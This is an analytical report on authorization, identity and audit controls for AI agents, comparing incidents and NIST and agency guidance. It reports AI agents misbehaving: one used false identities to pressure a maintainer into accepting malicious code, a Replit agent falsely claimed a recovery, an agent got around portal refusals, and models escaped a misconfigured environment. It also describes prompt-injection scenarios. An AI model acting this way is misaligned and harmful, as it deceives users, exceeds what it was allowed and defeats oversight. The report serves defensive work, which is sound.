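Two sources give the total number of evaluations as well as the number of incidents, and their rates differ widely. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 evaluation runs in July 2026, or about 8%. In one run, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. BeyondTrust's article cites an unnamed laboratory that disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about 0.004%.

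The first rate is nearly 2,000 times the second, but the tests were not comparable. The institute had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to find out what the models could do. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* therefore warns against reading the institute's figure as a failure rate for commercial products. The article calls for a common format for reports, including those on near-misses, that covers the task, the boundary crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects.

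Mandatory reporting in Australia would make disclosure less selective. It would probably increase the number of known incidents, at least at first, even if agents behaved no worse.

The four main cases compare as follows:

| | Drift | Replit | Medicare portal | Anthropic's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Deployed product | Deployed product | Training and evaluation | Evaluation |
| What was authorized | Drift's access to customers' Salesforce accounts | Building an application, with no changes during the freeze | Research on medical spending | Attacks on practice targets |
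| What was enforced | Salesforce accepted only valid tokens, but a thief could use them | Nothing enforced the freeze | The portal refused some requests, and the agent got around the refusals | The misconfigured environment did not contain the models |
| What was recorded | Queries made with Drift's tokens | The conversation, including the agent's false claim about recovery | The agent's run, in OpenAI's logs | Enough to identify three organizations and 15 systems |
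| Who noticed or disclosed it | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens; Google published details | The user | OpenAI, in a later review | Anthropic disclosed it |
| How long it took | 12 days from the first known theft to revocation | No wait for notification | 54 days to detection and 84 to notification | At least three months from the earliest breach to public disclosure |

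## Why the three are hard to meet together

Salesforce checked the stolen Drift tokens correctly, and the thieves still got the data because the tokens were valid. The report task can fail in much the same way without a thief. Suppose the assistant follows the planted line and sends the summary to Bob:

| Stage | Information available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The user's instruction | The policy permits only sending the approved summary to Alice |
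| Credential | The policy, reduced to a scope | The authorization server issues a valid token for "mail.send" |
| Mail service | The token and a message to Bob | The service verifies the token and delivers the message |
| Log | The token, the request and the outcome | The entry names the user and the agent, and records a permitted operation |

Someone who searched the log for refused or unauthenticated requests would find nothing wrong. An investigator would have to compare the log with the original policy to discover that the token was no longer restricted to Alice.

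The condition from Zhou and Zhang in the first section can reveal the problem before the assistant sends anything:

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

Here $M(P)$ is the token and the mail service's check, which implement the approved policy $P$. The set $\mathcal{E}(M(P))$ contains every effect they would allow, and the mapping $\alpha$ restates those effects in the policy's terms. Each restated effect must belong to $[\![P]\!]$, the set of effects that the policy permits. The controls can fail this test even if the assistant never tries to send a forbidden message.

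Small numbers make the condition easier to apply. Suppose the assistant can write to 200 addresses and attach any one of five files, and each message has one recipient and one attachment. That makes 1,000 possible messages, of which the policy permits one:

| What the mail service checks | Messages allowed | Messages that the policy forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Only the scope "mail.send" | 1,000 | 999 |
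| The scope and the attachment | 200 | 199 |
| The scope and the recipient | 5 | 4 |
| The scope, the recipient and the attachment | 1 | 0 |

Only the last row satisfies the condition. Checking only the recipient stops the message to Bob, but the assistant could still send Alice the raw records.

### When software can check the condition

Zhou and Zhang say that a program can check the condition if three requirements hold. One is that the policy and the descriptions of what each tool can do are written in a language in which the program can always reach an answer. Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules, qualifies, as do rules that choose from a fixed list of values. Conditions such as "the recipient is Alice" and "the attachment has this hash" can meet this requirement, but "the summary contains nothing embarrassing" cannot unless somebody first defines "embarrassing" in such terms.

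The mapping $\alpha$ must also include every resource or person that an action might reach. Suppose the address "partner-reports" is a mailing list that includes Alice and Bob. If $\alpha$ translates it as "Alice", the program will approve a message that Bob also receives. When the list's members are unknown, a safe mapping must assume anyone could be on it.

Finally, the agent must not be able to bypass the controls. If it can contact the mail server directly, the program's answer covers only some of the messages the agent can send.

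A policy that limits totals or the order of events requires comparing whole histories. If the user permits one message to Alice, sending it twice violates the policy, even though each copy would be acceptable alone.

### Narrow permissions and repeated questions

A system that sends no mail satisfies the condition, so a useful system also has to meet a lower limit. If $N$ is the set of effects that the task needs, the controls should satisfy

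$$N \subseteq \alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq [\![P]\!]$$

This is easy for the final message, because $N$ and $[\![P]\!]$ both contain only the approved summary going to Alice. It is much harder for the search for figures, because nobody can list the necessary files in advance. Narrow controls may then block useful work, as DRIFT's fixed plans did. A permissive policy avoids that, but it sets the upper limit so high that staying within it offers little protection.

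The user can widen the policy during the task, but a narrower original grant means she has to answer more requests, and consent fatigue makes each answer less reliable. Zhou and Zhang would ask her only about requests that expand the grant or ambiguities that affect whether an action is authorized. The prompt should explain what additional access she would grant and whether there is a less intrusive alternative. For Bob, it could explain that the change adds an outside recipient and that the assistant can finish the report without this change.

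Such a prompt is easier to judge than a bare email address. But software other than the agent should write it, because the planted line that led the agent to request Bob could also influence how the agent explains the request.

### Records that disclose what they protect

Keeping a full record can violate the policy. Suppose the company pays an outside monitoring service to store every message its agents send. When the assistant sends the summary to Alice, the monitoring service receives a copy, although the user said "to no one else". The company could explicitly permit that disclosure or send the service only a hash of the attachment.

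Identity information raises a similar question. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026), which considers how telecommunications networks should handle agents, asks how much information about an agent's identity and authority must be visible to the network, and how much can stay inside applications and security systems. In the report task, the mail service must be able to check that the grant covers Alice, but it doesn't need the reason she is getting the summary.

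### Short-lived credentials and long tasks

Short-lived tokens limit the damage from theft or a change of mind, but a long task needs many of them. The table shows an illustrative eight-hour task in which services do not check for revocation and each renewal has a 0.1% chance of failing:

| Token lifetime | Tokens needed | Longest time a token works after revocation | Chance of at least one failed renewal |
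|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96 | 5 minutes | 9.1% |
| 1 hour | 8 | 1 hour | 0.7% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 8 hours | 0% |

Retrying would fix most isolated failures, but not a long outage at the authorization server. Checking a central policy service at every action creates the same problem. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the access-control vendor Permit.io, asks what should happen when that service is unavailable. Blocking every action can halt important work, but allowing every action removes the protection.

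The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile can make longer-lived tokens safer to use. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes it as a standard way for cooperating services to exchange security events. The mail service could receive notice that the user had cancelled the report and reduce the assistant's access before its token expired. This works only with services that take part.

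Frequent renewal can also make records harder to follow if the agent gets a new identifier each time. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol from the company ChainIT, gives each agent an identifier that never changes, even when its keys do, so an investigator can connect the agent's actions in the first hour of a task with those in the eighth.

Automatic renewal does not include a check on whether the agent should still have its permissions. A new five-minute token with the old scope therefore does not address "identity drift," in which an agent's capabilities change while its authorization stays the same. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, lists this drift among the risks of agents, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*.

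### Controls in different hands

If the company rents the assistant and the mail service from two vendors, four organizations hold parts of the evidence:

| Organization | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| The user's employer | The policy and any approval | What the vendors' software can do |
| The assistant's vendor | What the agent read and which tools it called | What the employer's policy permits |
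| The mail provider | The token, the recipient and the outcome | The user's instruction |
| Alice's organization | What Alice received | Whether anyone else received it |

Parnes points out that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps, while the customer has the logs of its own login service, cloud accounts and data. He advises customers to look for unusual behaviour in those logs.

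That helps with detection, but it does not let anyone check Zhou and Zhang's condition for the whole task. The mail provider can determine that its service would deliver to Bob, but not that the policy forbids it. The employer has the policy but may not know that a vendor's tool copies data elsewhere. They could share more information, but that would mean more disclosure.

NIST's identity project initially left out part of this problem. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project was not aimed at external agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might be. Services Australia had to deal with such an agent at its Medicare portal.

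### NIST's tenets and the six agencies' guidance

NIST published its ten tenets on October 27, 2026, in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a post by Harold Booth, Bill Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Tom Clancy. The tenets cover both company and consumer uses. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the six national cyber agencies published in May, is broader. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* page describes it as covering threats to agents, weaknesses inside them and risks from their own behaviour, along with best practices and ways to prepare for future risks. It is for organizations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI* (2026).

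The table groups the protections in Biometric Update's summary of the tenets, together with the main advice from the agencies, by the problem each one mainly serves:

| Problem | NIST's tenets | The six agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Keep access minimal, temporary and revocable; involve people when the stakes rise | Grant no broad access to sensitive data or critical systems; start with low-risk tasks |
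| Access control | Separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try; make access decisions deterministic | Do not rely on permissions checked only at startup |
| Accountability | Give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it; keep a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter | Compare agents' reports with independent logs; give agents no write access to logs |

According to Biometric Update, stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic decisions. A deterministic decision gives the same answer whenever the request and the rules are the same, which a model may not do. In the report task, delegation identifies whose authority the assistant is using, and least privilege limits that authority to Alice. Policy separation keeps the planted line from changing the limit, and a deterministic check refuses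 the message to Bob. If the limit never reaches the mail service, the other three protections do not stop the message.

The tenets are design principles, and NIST has not yet demonstrated them working together. It plans to build examples from commercially available products and publish a practice guide with the architectures and lessons learned.

*Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), a news summary, says that the agencies recommend agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly could not let the report assistant read confidential sales records. A&O Shearman describes a gradual approach that starts with lower-risk tasks, which would let the company add the report later. Either way, the agencies' advice avoids some of the conflicts above by making the agent less useful.

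### Extending existing identity standards

In their August NIST post, Fisher and Galluzzo argue for building on OAuth, SPIFFE and similar standards. Companies can already issue tokens that are short-lived, narrowly scoped and limited to one service, so many of the failures described in earlier sections come from not using what exists. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, similarly argues that all traditional security controls still apply, because an agent combines ordinary software with a model that calls tools. Agents also have ordinary software weaknesses, such as confused deputies and stolen sessions.

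The existing standards are also becoming more precise. AuthZEN, from the OpenID Foundation, gives services a common way to request decisions from a separate policy service. The mail service could use it to check whether this assistant may send this file to Bob. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also lists an AWS product that checks each of an agent's requests at a gateway, using written rules instead of a model. In early 2026, Mastercard and Google released Verifiable Intent, an open standard that links an agent's purchase to a person's authorization.

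This appears to be the majority view among those who sent NIST about 650 responses to its concept paper. Galluzzo told a conference that the community disagrees about whether standards should be evolutionary or revolutionary, but the evolutionary camp is larger, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. People who answer such requests tend to work on identity systems already, so the size of each camp does not show which approach works better.

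Critics reply that agents differ too much from the users and programs these standards were designed for. John Fiske, who chairs Kantara's group on digital identity risk, said that the group had meant to extend its risk framework to agents but found that agents needed their own. Agents can run for seconds or indefinitely, people can copy them in large numbers, and there is no standard process for issuing their credentials. These differences are a good reason to list agents' risks separately, but a separate list does not show that OAuth needs replacing.

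SC Media's *After the identity fix* raises a stronger objection. In its scenario, a user asks an agent to summarize a PDF, and hidden instructions in the file lead the agent to change a customer's email address to the attacker's and trigger a password reset. Every credential is narrow and short-lived, and every tool call passes its check, yet the user asked for neither action. Better identity standards can record this attack accurately without preventing it.

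The OpenID Foundation's threat-modelling group acknowledged in a filing to NIST (2026) that people and agents expect detailed results from identity infrastructure that is still maturing. Some proposed extensions are also at an early stage. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* notes that an IETF draft on agent authentication and authorization is an individual submission, not a standard.

### Checking authority at each action

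David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies, commenting on the August post, argues that identifying an agent does not establish its authority to act. He wants systems to check each consequential action against recognized authority, even after they have identified the agent and granted it access, and not to carry out the action if they cannot establish that authority. Hushmesh, another company that commented, says agents working across organizations require a new architecture. A company that deals with an outside agent also has to trust the people, keys and infrastructure behind it, and Hushmesh wants cryptographic links that make these dependencies verifiable.

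ChainIT's protocol applies a similar idea by checking that every condition on a list holds at the moment an action takes effect. In Project Navi's proposal to NIST for agents that develop software, the untrusted agent, a broker and a program with the necessary privileges run in separate containers. The broker handles "capability leases", or permissions for limited use.

The best argument for these designs is that authority can change while a token stays valid. The user may cancel the report, or another agent may have spent the shared budget. A check immediately before the action can detect such changes, but a token issued that morning does not reflect them. A capability for sending one file to Alice would also preserve the restriction that "mail.send" omits.

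However, the check still needs a correct policy and accurate facts. Services would also have to support the new credentials, and the mail provider may have little reason to adopt a system that few customers use. All four proposals come from companies or groups promoting their own designs.

The word "revolutionary" overstates the disagreement. AuthZEN supports authorization queries about a single message, and a detailed OAuth request can limit a token to Alice and one attachment. A company could therefore get much of the benefit internally from existing standards. The case for new architecture is stronger across organizations, where no shared login or policy service exists.

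### Relying on the model's judgment

One reader of the August post objected that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". For example, a rule about who can receive messages would miss payroll figures in a message to Alice, but a model that understands the task might notice them. Pankit Desai of the security company Sequretek makes the same distinction in PCQuest's *From human users to AI agents*. An employee may recognize that something she has permission to do falls outside her job, but he warns that companies cannot assume an agent will.

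Neither of them proposes replacing permissions with the model's judgment. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's automatic reviewer come closest in practice, but explicit rules or a sandbox still limit what they can approve. The argument for going further is that rules cannot anticipate every situation and that models are getting better at resisting planted instructions. In Progent's tests, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4, a far lower rate than with GPT-4o.

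An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 6.8% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

$$1 - (1 - 0.068)^{10} \approx 0.51$$

The figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent, but it shows why an occasional failure matters more in security than in most uses of a model. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) reports the view that probabilistic compliance is not enough and that ordinary code outside the model must make the final decision. NIST also says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The high miss rate that Ji and colleagues found in auto mode supports this view, although the requests in their test were deliberately ambiguous.

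A model's judgment can be useful without replacing the rules. Let $A$ be the actions that the rules allow and $J$ the actions that the model considers appropriate. If an action needs both, the system allows only

$$A \cap J \subseteq A$$

so a mistaken or manipulated model can never add a permission. It can still catch the payroll figures, or wrongly block a legitimate message. If the model could override the rules, the system would allow $A \cup J$, and a planted line that fooled the model could send the summary to Bob.

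### What companies have adopted

Most of the evidence on adoption measures attitudes or the number of projects. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* reports a survey of 400 security leaders by Omdia, a research firm owned by Informa TechTarget. They reported being involved in 22 agent projects each, or 16 at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. A slight majority regarded agents as a category of identity separate from service accounts and API keys. The project counts suggest that many companies run enough agents to need common controls, but a security leader can consider agents a separate category and still give them shared keys.

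A KuppingerCole report commissioned by Ping Identity concludes that companies are deploying agents faster than they can govern them (described in Biometric Update's *AI agents operating continuously at machine speed are breaking human-centric IAM*). The report also warns that agents can bypass a control by combining permissions that are each legitimate separately. Ping sells products for this problem, so the findings need independent confirmation.

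The academic studies in earlier sections provide some evidence. Wu and colleagues found that few developers log or audit their agents, and Dai and colleagues found no agent framework whose records outsiders can check independently. But developers who use coding agents may differ from companies with central security teams, and none of these studies measured how often a restriction in an approved policy reaches the service that must enforce it.

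### Testing the controls together

An ordinary test can miss this failure if it records only what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant sends the approved summary to Alice in all 100 runs of the report task. It would get a perfect score even if the mail service would have accepted all 999 forbidden messages in the earlier example.

Zhou and Zhang therefore propose testing both what agents do and which unauthorized effects remain possible. Each task would come with an explicit grant and independent rules for judging the recorded effects, so that an agent could use any permitted plan. Testers would then cause problems on purpose, for example by offering a plan that needs too much access, planting a written request for a wider grant, dropping a restriction when issuing a credential, or making two agents retry a purchase while the user revokes permission.

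The testers would separately count the forbidden actions the system blocked, the forbidden actions it carried out, and the permitted plans it wrongly rejected. They would also examine unused permissions and record completed tasks, interruptions to the user, delay and the amount of computation used. A system then couldn't earn a high score by refusing everything or asking the user about every step.

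Some existing tests cover parts of this. Meng and colleagues used attack scripts in place of a browser agent, so their result did not depend on whether a model would attempt the attacks. Zhou and Zhang propose a benchmark that would extend the idea to a whole workflow, including delegation, credentials and permission changes, but they have not built it.

Its designers would have to decide how to score the forbidden effects that remain possible. If they simply counted them, sending the raw records to Alice would count as one effect and sending the approved summary to 199 other people would count as 199, although the records might do more harm. Weighting the effects by harm would be more informative, but companies would disagree about the weights.
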